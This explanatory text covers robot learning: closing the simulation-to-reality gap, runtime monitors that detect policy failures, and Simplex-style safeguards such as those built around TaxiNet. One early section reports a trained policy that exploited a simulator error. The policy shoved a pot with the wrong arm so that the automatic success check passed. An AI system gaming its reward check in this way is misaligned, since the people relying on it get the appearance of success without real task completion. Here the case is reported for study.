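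Most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested how much this matters by adding springs to the joints of a simulated humanoid whose policies had been trained without them. Three policies trained with standard methods were told to walk at 0.8 metres a second, and they averaged 0.42 metres a second without the springs. When the springs were added, two of the policies collapsed and the third made no progress.

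### A shove that counts as success

Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors more harmful than random mistakes, because it searches for whatever earns reward. If a movement earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong, training reinforces it.

*Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a task with a can and a pot in which a two-armed robot should use its left arm when the can is on the left. Some policies used the right arm instead and hit the pot, which stood in the way. In simulation, the collision pushed the pot unrealistically far, and the objects ended up where the automatic success check required. On the real robot, the same collision moved the pot much less, so the attempt often failed.

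The researchers recorded this shove in 5 of 25 real trials with one training method and in none with their own method, which favours cleaner movements. The robot succeeded cleanly in only 2 of 25 trials with the first method and 6 of 25 with theirs, so removing the shortcut did not make it reliable. A stricter check, such as requiring the correct arm to lift the can, would remove the reward for this shove, but engineers have to know about a shortcut before they can write a rule against it.

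### Measuring the robot

One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did this for a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a load of about a third of its weight. They recorded the robot's movements and replayed the same commands in many simulations at once, each with different values for mass, balance and motor strength. In simplified form, they looked for the values θ that minimise

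error(θ) = Σₜ |real state at t − simulated state at t, given θ|²

Gentle walking provides little data on how the motors behave near their limits, so the researchers used their first estimates to choose more informative commands, recorded the robot again and refined those estimates.

Their motor model allows for torque that levels off:

actual torque = κ · tanh(requested torque / κ)

If κ is 20 newton metres, a command for 5 produces 4.9, but a command for 40 produces only 19.3. A policy trained with ideal motors, which deliver the full 40, would make the robot jump short. Fitting κ separately for the hip, thigh and calf motors cut the error in a forward jump by 45 per cent. Multiplying every torque by a constant instead raised the error by 30 per cent compared with no correction.

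The table shows errors on the real robot, relative to a policy trained with the standard model and modest randomisation (1.00).

| Task | Much wider randomisation | Measured values, modest randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Tilting the body | 0.85 | 0.73 |

With the measured values, the robot missed its target on an 85-centimetre jump by 3.6 centimetres.

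*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, 2026) warns that values measured for one simulator may not work in another, because each calculates physics differently. A team that has invested in measurements may therefore find it hard to switch simulators. Morgenstein also argues that a very faithful simulator can make learning harder, since real-world limits leave the policy less room to explore.

### Learning how the motors respond

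Some motors are too complicated to describe with a short formula. ANYmal's contain springs and several layers of control software, and Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a hand-written model without much success. They then trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded position, using the current values and those from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier.

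Collecting the data took less than four minutes, because all 12 joints supplied examples at once. On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model. When the policies controlled the robot, these errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, because its movements differed from those in the recordings. The network was still accurate enough for ANYmal to run at 1.5 metres a second, faster than its previous record of 1.2.

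The method became common for four-legged robots, but as *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) points out, it needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a robot platform for competitive play, avoids the need for these sensors by predicting the next velocity instead of the torque. Its motor model was trained on about 12.5 minutes of recordings. Policies trained with this model worked on the real machine without randomisation, whereas policies trained with randomised but idealised physics failed.

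Learned motor models, like other learned models, tend to be less accurate on inputs unlike their training data. On a heavy hydraulic robot, a purpose-built model predicted torque more accurately than three kinds of neural network, according to *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026). A network trained on one robot's motors may also not suit another robot of the same type.

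### Randomising the physics

Engineers can also accept that the simulator is wrong and vary it. In domain randomisation, each simulated attempt uses different physical values, and training maximises the average reward:

Σ p(ξ) · J(policy, ξ), summed over the sets of values ξ

where p(ξ) is how often each set occurs in training. For a humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms, Cha and colleagues varied friction and the mass of each body part between 60 and 140 per cent of their normal values, and added delays of up to 10 milliseconds. If the real robot lies somewhere within these ranges, the policy has practised on something like it.

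A policy trained with too little variation depends on details that exist only in the simulator. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained one policy without random physics or sensor noise. The policy survived 95 per cent of runs at one level in simulated tests that also left these out. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

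Too much variation in simulation makes a policy cautious. Suppose a drone descending at 5 metres a second must stop. It needs about 1.7 metres if its motors can lift 1.75 times its weight, but only 0.3 metres if they can lift five times its weight. A policy that can't tell which drone it controls must brake early enough for the weaker one, so it flies the stronger one far below its ability. Wide randomisation made the Go2's jumps less accurate, although it helped with tilting the body.

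Very wide ranges can also make the task too hard to learn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Engineers can also adjust the ranges during training. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that automatic domain randomisation starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough. OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

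Wider parameter ranges don't help if the simulator lacks the relevant physics. For example, no combination of masses and friction values makes a rigid joint springy. Cha and colleagues therefore added torques that depended on how the robot was moving. They generated these torques with a small, untrained neural network and gave it new random weights for each attempt, so the policy faced a different disturbance in each one.

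The real humanoid walked about equally well on a laboratory floor whether its policy was trained with the new method or with ordinary randomisation. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomisation and crossed with every policy trained with the new method. The mat was at most two metres long, so this is good evidence about soft ground but not about long walks.

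### Adapting during flight

A policy with a memory can avoid much of the caution by inferring which robot it controls. Eschmann and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one small network to imitate them all. This network isn't given the drone's mass or motor strength, so it has to infer them from how the drone responds to recent commands. The researchers could read the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory quite accurately, although they had not trained it to estimate this.

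The same network controlled ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The average error was 11 centimetres on a figure-eight lasting 10 seconds and 20 centimetres on one lasting 5.5 seconds. On the faster course, a small drone called the Crazyflie strayed by 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for an earlier policy trained specially for it, so the network's flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. But the network relies heavily on velocity readings to infer how the drone responds, which may be why late readings made some drones bob.

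Another approach is to keep training the policy while the drone flies. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a real drone learned to hold its position in an unfamiliar wind after two or three updates to its policy.

### Correcting the simulator with recordings

Engineers can also use recordings to correct a simulator without finding out exactly what is wrong with it. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid copying athletes' movements. They first trained policies in an ordinary simulator and recorded the real robot using them. They then trained a second network, Δ, to adjust each action so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had:

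next state = simulator(state, action + Δ(state, action))

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction Δ learns to reduce the simulated leg actions, so a jump that failed on the robot fails in simulation too. The researchers continued training the policy in this corrected simulator, where it learned to compensate. The robot runs the improved policy without Δ.

The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that was not in the recordings. The second result matters more because a correction that fit only the recordings would not have helped there. But the reported real-robot comparisons cover only these two movements.

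Collecting the recordings also broke two robots, whose motors overheated. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 clips, so the team settled for 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. Later work on robot hands tries to make collection easier. *DexFormer* (2026) describes one method, DexNDM, which learns a separate model of each joint from data the hand gathers by itself, then trains a second controller to correct the first. SERNF instead continued training on the real hand, in seven rounds of 15 minutes, because the gap between simulation and the real hand was so large.

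### Good predictions for one step only

A team with enough recordings can replace the whole simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined one such model for a newer version of ANYmal. Training uses 100 predicted steps at a time, or two seconds of movement. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can grow, as they do in a cloned policy.

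Single-step tests can miss errors in a learned simulator that grow over longer predictions. When Singh removed the 30 per cent of the network's weights closest to zero, the model kept 90 per cent of its skill one step ahead but only 39 per cent after two seconds. Singh also trained 18 copies of the model further on new data. All of them predicted movement better than the original, one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. The released recordings contain no falls, so a model can't learn from them how a robot falls. Singh tested the policies in a conventional simulator, not on a robot, but the results are a strong reason to judge a learned simulator by the policies it produces.

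Engineers also use learned dynamics models inside conventional controllers. In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to predict the results of many command sequences, carries out the first command of the best one, then plans again from the new state. Replanning corrects many small errors, but every new plan still relies on the same model.

Such a model becomes less accurate as the motors wear, and Sinha and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous. Suppose the drone that could lift 1.75 times its weight has lost 10 per cent of its thrust. Descending at 5 metres a second, it now needs 2.2 metres to stop instead of 1.7. If the controller still uses the old model and brakes at the last moment that model allows, the drone hits the ground. Replanning can't prevent the crash once the motors are at full power.

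### Hot and worn motors

Motor performance can change within a single session. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) tested a small arm on a lifting task, with 20 attempts per condition. The arm succeeded every time when cool, 75 per cent of the time when the shoulder motor was above 50°C, and 70 per cent when the wrist was hot too. The policy was the same throughout, so an engineer who tested it only on a cool arm would have overestimated its reliability.

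Wear acts more slowly, and its effects vary. Sagar and Senanayake report that the OpenVLA-OFT team blamed worn joints for a sharp drop in a two-armed robot's success after several weeks. But ANYmal's policies still worked after more than three months of heavy use, even with a new drive whose spring was three times stiffer. Hwangbo's team had varied the robot's mass and balance during training, which may have helped.

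Randomising joint wear during training may not be enough if the policy can't detect which joint is weak. In the simulated tests in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), policies that received each joint's condition as an input consistently did better than policies trained on the same random degradation without that input.

Sagar and Senanayake's remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second network, which uses the motors' temperature, current and voltage to adjust each command before it reaches them. This raised the hot arm's success rate to 85 per cent in both conditions, which is only two or three more successes in 20 attempts. In simulated tests where the motors weakened differently from the network's training data, success rose from 25.6 to 31.8 per cent. A simple formula that strengthened commands to offset the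 expected loss reached 30.6 per cent, so most of the benefit may come simply from using the motor readings.

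## Can a robot tell that its model is failing?

A temperature sensor can warn that a hot motor has made an arm less reliable, but most causes of failure have no dedicated sensor, so a runtime monitor has to infer from other evidence that a model is failing. In tests on robot arms, the best monitors catch most failures. They also interrupt some successful attempts, and some of their alarms come too late to help.

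### Five signs of trouble

The table uses the household arm to illustrate the main kinds of evidence.

| Sign | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | The camera image resembles nothing in the training data | A failure in a familiar kitchen |
| Disagreement | Two cameras or two models put the cup in different places | An error that both share |
| Uncertainty | The model gives its chosen answer a low probability | A confident mistake |
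| Inconsistent plans | One action chunk passes left of the cup, the next passes right | A steady reach for the wrong cup |
| Slow progress | The cup is still on the table after 30 seconds | A sudden collision |

Engineers developed many of these checks for perception before applying them to whole policies. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a check for robots with two cameras side by side. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the left image but nothing at the matching place in the right image, it has probably missed the pedestrian in the right image. Another monitor uses lidar to locate the road and compares the result with a camera model's output.

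Engineers can also train a second model on recorded successes and failures to predict when the first will fail. One such system learned from a robot's earlier visits how well its pedestrian detector worked at each location, and allowed the robot to run autonomously only where it predicted the detector would work well.

### Why a confident model may be wrong

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities. With only two classes, vehicle and bicycle, the formula is

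P(vehicle) = eᵛ / (eᵛ + eᵇ)

where v and b are the two scores. Suppose the network has learned that vehicles are longer than bicycles, and v exceeds b by 1 for every metre of length beyond two metres. A car four metres long then gets a probability of 88 per cent. A fallen tree eight metres long gets 99.8 per cent, so the model is more confident about the tree than about the car.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither class". Training also adjusts the scores only where there are examples, so it does not prevent an extreme score for a tree. Rahman and colleagues note that neural networks often make confident mistakes on data unlike their training data, which is where a robot most needs a warning.

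Comparing several models can work better. Models trained separately tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. But training five copies of a large VLA takes a lot of compute. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) instead makes four altered copies of π0.5 by adding small random changes to its weights. The original controls the robot, and a monitor measures how much the five models' predicted actions differ.

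They compared this with drawing five actions from the unaltered model, which can produce different actions for the same image. That variation may be harmless, since a person can also reach around a cup on either side.

The researchers tested both methods on 6,000 rollouts under the changed conditions of LIBERO-PRO. They measured the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The method that uses altered copies averaged 87 per cent, and the method that uses repeated samples averaged 81 per cent.

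Results varied widely between sets of tasks. In one set where the researchers moved the objects, the altered copies scored 96 per cent. In another such set, the altered copies scored only 64 per cent and the repeated samples 48 per cent, although the policy failed in 79 per cent of those attempts. The copies may all have reached for the same memorised place and so agreed on the wrong action.

### Sentinel: comparing successive plans

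Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined two checks in a monitor named Sentinel. The first, STAC, looks for inconsistent plans. If a policy predicts 16 actions and carries out 8 before planning again, two successive chunks both cover the next 8 steps. STAC compares the old and new plans for those steps and adds up the differences:

score = Σ distance(old plan, new plan), summed over every replanning so far

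Suppose the distance is usually about 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 2.5. A normal attempt with 20 replannings ends with a total score of about 2 and raises no alarm. If the policy is erratic from the start and the distance is 0.3 each time, the score passes the threshold at the ninth replanning.

Each "plan" here is a large batch of sampled chunks. If half the samples in each batch pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the batches match and the distance between them is small. Comparing only one sample from each batch could give a false alarm, because one might pass on the left and the other on the right.

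STAC can't detect a policy that puts an object in the wrong place without acting erratically. Sentinel's second check therefore sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies whether the robot is failing. This check could also detect a motionless arm like the one in Cowling's experiment.

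The researchers trained one policy to close a box with two simulated robots and another to push a chair with a real robot. They tested the box policy on familiar boxes and boxes with new dimensions. The chair test had ten successful and ten failed attempts.

| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among sampled actions | 26% | 4% | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
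| Unusual images | 100% | 32% | – | – |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In every attempt with an unfamiliar box, the image check correctly detected that the box was new and raised an alarm. The policy still closed the box in 41 per cent of these attempts, so an alarm didn't necessarily mean that the policy would fail.

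Most failures in this box test involved erratic movement, so STAC alone caught nearly all of them, and the second check mainly added false alarms. In other simulated tests, where most failures occurred because the robot failed to make progress, STAC caught only 44 per cent. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 per cent but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

With unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised alarms after 14.7 seconds on average, and the vision-language model, GPT-4o, after 21. GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the researchers relied on it only for failures that are not urgent. They describe Sentinel as detecting failures while they happen, not before.

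### SAFE: using the policy's internal activations

Sampling many action chunks is slow for a large VLA. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) instead uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers its last layer computes to produce an action. A small network converts them into a failure score at each step in less than a millisecond. By comparison, drawing ten samples made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

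Engineers train the small network on successful and failed rollouts from several tasks. The researchers hoped it would also work on new tasks, because the activations of some policies looked similar during failures, whatever the task.

In the simulated LIBERO tests, the simulator stops when a robot succeeds, so failed attempts last longer. A detector that only counted seconds would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers compared all attempts at a task over the same length of time.

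The table shows the AUC on tasks that the researchers had kept out of the detector's training.

| Policy and test | Policy's own output probabilities | STAC | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 54% | – | 73% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 69% | 85% | 80% |
| π0, LIBERO | – | 48% | 73% |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | – | 62% | 85% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 49% | – | 64% |

The output probabilities were little better than guessing for OpenVLA and for the real arm, which supports the argument against trusting a model's confidence.

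STAC was the best of the three for π0-FAST but no better than guessing for π0, perhaps because the two policies fail differently. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) watched failed attempts for *FailureSpot* and found that π0-FAST often swung the arm about, whereas π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, which can look like a consistent plan. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to STAC, which had 10 samples per step instead of the 256 in its original tests.

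On the real arm, SAFE's AUC was 87 per cent on new attempts at familiar tasks but only 64 per cent on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers suggest that the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

An AUC doesn't measure how a monitor performs at a particular threshold. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured SAFE's balanced accuracy in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm, so a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 50 per cent. On unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, SAFE scored 78 per cent with OpenVLA and 80 per cent with π0. On a real arm moving cubes, it scored 99 per cent on familiar tasks and 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

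With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. Some of these early warnings may come from recognising tasks or starting positions that are usually hard for the policy. Such warnings would still be useful, but they wouldn't show that SAFE had detected anything going wrong.

### Choosing the threshold

Sentinel, SAFE and most of their successors set their thresholds by conformal calibration. Engineers first record some successful attempts and note the highest alarm score in each. With n attempts and a target false-alarm rate α, Lee and Har set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where

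k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 successful attempts and a target of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new attempt's score exceeds it.

The method works because the score of a new successful attempt under the same conditions is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 per cent. This holds whatever the alarm score measures and however the scores are distributed.

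The number of attempts limits how strict the target can be. With 19 attempts, a target of 5 per cent already puts the threshold at the highest score. With ten, the number Agia's team had for the chair, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent (1 in 11). The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, so the true rate for one particular set of 99 attempts could well be 3 or 8 per cent.

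Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures. If a broken monitor gives every attempt a random score, calibration still limits its false alarms to 5 per cent, but the monitor also catches only 5 per cent of the failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing failure detection would require failed attempts in the calibration data too.

### When conditions change after calibration

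The false-alarm guarantee covers only attempts comparable to those in the calibration set. In the SAFE experiments, the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks was higher than the target on three of the five benchmarks.

Lee and Har calibrated several monitors on ordinary LIBERO tasks and kept the same thresholds under changed conditions. In one set of tasks with new surroundings, the policy still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Two monitors designed to detect unusual activations had a balanced accuracy of only 51 per cent, and their alarms came less than 4 per cent of the way through the attempt. These monitors had probably flagged almost every attempt at the first check.

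These monitors can still be useful on a narrow task. When the researchers replaced a real robot arm's usual green cup with a black one, a monitor for unusual activations had a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the method that uses altered copies of the policy.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the attempt, because scores may naturally rise or fall as a task proceeds. But a robot may work more slowly under new conditions, so a threshold meant for the moment of grasping might apply while the arm is still approaching the cup. Lee and Har used a constant threshold for this reason.

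Engineers can also include changed conditions in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant objects to scenes and reworded instructions, then ran the policy again. They used the new rollouts to train a SAFE detector and to set its threshold. In simulation, changing both the scene and the wording worked better than changing only one.

Each detector's F1 score combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The scores are averages over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90 per cent.

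| Policy and test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped every time, but on the real arm with π0, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had a higher F1 score than either detector. Such a monitor would be useless because it would stop every successful attempt. It would score well because the policies failed often in these tests and F1 does not count successful attempts that are correctly left alone. Still, the detectors' low scores suggest that they missed many failures.

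Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. If the robot meets a kind of change they did not include, the threshold may be wrong again.

### Finding the moment when a failure begins

SAFE's training labels are also inaccurate, because SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as failing. If an arm drops a pot at step 300 of a 500-step attempt, the steps before the drop are labeled as failing too, even though the arm was working normally. The detector may therefore raise its alarm too early or too late.

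Ma and colleagues had people mark the step at which failures began. Marking every recording would take too long, so their method, FailureSpot, first trains a detector on rough labels computed from the policy's actions, treating inconsistent or unusually large movements as signs of failure. People then mark only the recordings about which the detector is least certain, which were about 15 per cent of the total.

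The researchers measured how well SAFE and FailureSpot separated failing steps from normal ones on unfamiliar tasks. With π0, SAFE had an AUC of 77 per cent and FailureSpot 91 per cent. With π0-FAST, the figures were 82 and 86 per cent. FailureSpot did not improve on SAFE with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

With only the rough labels and no human labels, the π0 detector did worse than guessing, probably because repeated failed grasps are very consistent.

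Park and colleagues avoid these extra labels altogether. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, pairs a failed attempt with a successful one and compares only the highest score in each:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in failed attempt + highest score in successful attempt)

Here m is the target gap between the two scores. If m is 1 and the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the two scores apart. This doesn't require raising the score of every normal step before the pot falls. A second part of the loss finds the sharpest rise in the failed attempt's score and encourages higher scores after it than before.

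On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, Hide-and-Seek had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE. It scored 91 per cent against 80 for moving cubes, and 97 per cent against 88 for kitchen tasks. In simulation, Park and colleagues also tested a vision-language model as a monitor. Hide-and-Seek was more accurate than that model (84 per cent against 71) and took 0.001 seconds per check instead of 2.3.

### Why most alarms can be false

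Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures but also flags 5 per cent of the successful attempts. The monitor would then raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt would fail | 18 | 2 |
| Attempt would succeed | 49 | 931 |

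Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones because 980 attempts succeed and only 20 fail.

Most published tests use policies that fail much more often. If the same monitor were used with a policy that failed in 40 per cent of attempts, 360 of its 390 alarms would be correct. Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the monitor stays the same. At a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, only about one alarm in 29 would be correct.

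If 2 per cent of attempts fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.8 per cent for most alarms to be correct. A conformal target of 1 per cent requires at least 99 successful attempts for calibration. It also raises the alarm threshold, so the detector will usually miss more failures.

Engineers could instead require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If both had the same error rates and their mistakes were independent, the 1,000 attempts would produce about 16 correct alarms and only two or three false ones. But two monitors that use the same camera image will often make the same mistakes. Requiring agreement would also work poorly for Sentinel, because its two checks are meant to catch different failures. It raises an alarm when either check does, which catches more failures but can also produce more false alarms.

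Whether 49 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. A person might check a video of a dishwashing arm in a few seconds, but a delivery drone might have to land after every alarm.

### Alarms that come too late

In Sentinel's tests, a failure counts as caught if the alarm comes at any time during the failed attempt. An alarm after a glass has broken therefore counts as much as one before the arm touches it. If 6 of the 18 correct alarms in the example came after the damage, only 12 would be useful, compared with 49 false ones.

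An alarm is early enough only if the robot still has time to respond. A gripper moving at half a metre a second towards a glass 20 centimetres away will hit it in 0.4 seconds. SAFE can compute a score in that time, but a vision-language model that needs 2.3 seconds can't. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was already too late to stop.

Many monitors compute a score only when the policy plans, so computing it faster doesn't make the checks more frequent. If the robot carries out 16 actions at 30 a second before replanning, the monitor checks about once every half second, and the gripper can hit a glass between checks. A late alarm is less of a problem when an arm has stalled, since the robot loses time but breaks nothing.

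*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an action chunk before the robot carries it out, to try to warn of failure earlier. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current image. Another uses that image and the proposed actions to predict a compact description of the scene after the movement, and the monitor estimates the risk of failure from that prediction too. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high.

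The table compares ReAP with three other monitors on LIBERO. FIPER looks for both unusual images and uncertainty about actions, while Diff-DAgger uses only a measure of uncertainty from the policy's action generator. Alarm time is the average share of a failed attempt that passed before the alarm, counting a missed failure as 100 per cent.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: alarm time |
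|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 69% | 64% | 87% | 38% |
| FIPER | 81% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Diff-DAgger | – | – | 53% | 16% |
| ReAP | 77% | 33% | 87% | 40% |

Diff-DAgger raised the earliest alarms, but its accuracy was close to guessing. A monitor can always warn early by raising an alarm in nearly every attempt, so engineers have to consider both measures. FIPER was the most accurate with OpenVLA, but its alarm came on average four-fifths of the way through a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues reduced this to a third, with slightly lower accuracy. With π0, however, ReAP was no earlier or more accurate than SAFE, which does not predict the result of the movement.

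## Can conventional safeguards contain a model that is wrong?

An alarm is useful only if the robot can then do something safe. Engineers can surround a learned model with simpler components that limit the effects of its mistakes. These safeguards can contain even a badly wrong model, but only if they receive correct information about the danger and act while the robot can still reach a safe state.

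The idea is attractive in aviation, where developers must show that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains why a neural network can't meet this standard. Engineers can't trace anything in its code to a requirement, so they can't rule out unintended behavior. The proposed design allows for such behavior and prevents it from endangering the aircraft.

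### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, normally runs the robot. A simpler controller that engineers trust serves as a backup, and often all it can do is stop the robot safely. A monitor switches control between the two.

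The monitor must switch to the simple backup controller while that controller can still recover. The drone described earlier needs 1.7 metres to stop its descent, so a backup that takes over when the drone is 1 metre above the ground can't prevent a crash. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the backup can always keep the robot safe, and the monitor switches before the robot leaves that set.

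Proving in advance that a backup works from every such state can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. Before a new command takes effect, the system checks whether a safe backup plan could follow it. If the check fails, it uses the last plan that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though their neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

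### TaxiNet: steering an aircraft by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft on the ground, is an example of what a safeguard has to handle. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

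Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system without safeguards in a flight simulator. They varied the weather, the time of day and the starting position, which could be up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

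| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The original network did poorly in the early morning and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. The aircraft also veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, every failed run they repeated met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures. Retraining fixed the time-of-day problem, but the version in the last row still handled the crossing badly.

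Cofer's team built a Simplex system around a network of this kind. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three other ways:

- A satellite-positioning monitor adds up the measured velocity over time.
- A conventional vision program looks for the centreline's edges in the image.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, for use when the other two are unavailable.

The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence and orders the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, taxi slowly or stop. It also checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, so that the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after a temporary intervention. Engineers generated the selection and switching software from formal specifications, with a proof that it meets them. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the satellite signal.

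The orders depend partly on where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Suppose it rolls at 5 metres a second, heads 30 degrees away from the centreline and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 6.25 metres to stop and moves 3.1 metres sideways while stopping. A monitor that waits until the aircraft is 3 metres from the edge therefore acts too late. At half the speed, the sideways movement is 0.8 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate, which may make a full stop unnecessary.

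To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation includes a few such runs but gives no failure rate, so the design can work, but how often it would is unknown.

### A fallback that starts too late

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, measured how much a fallback helped. They calculated the starting states from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, then trained a second network to recognise camera images from those states. Whenever this second network flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres a second.

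The fallback reduced the share of states that led off the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. It could not keep an aircraft on the runway if it started too close to the edge. It also braked very gently. Even if every image were flagged, at 25 images a second, an aircraft rolling at 5 metres a second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop.

The detector's training data also had a gap. None of its training runways had yellow lines, so it often missed the failures that yellow lines caused in TaxiNet on one test runway. A conventional backup can't help if a learned monitor fails to activate it. Cofer asks in the slides whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

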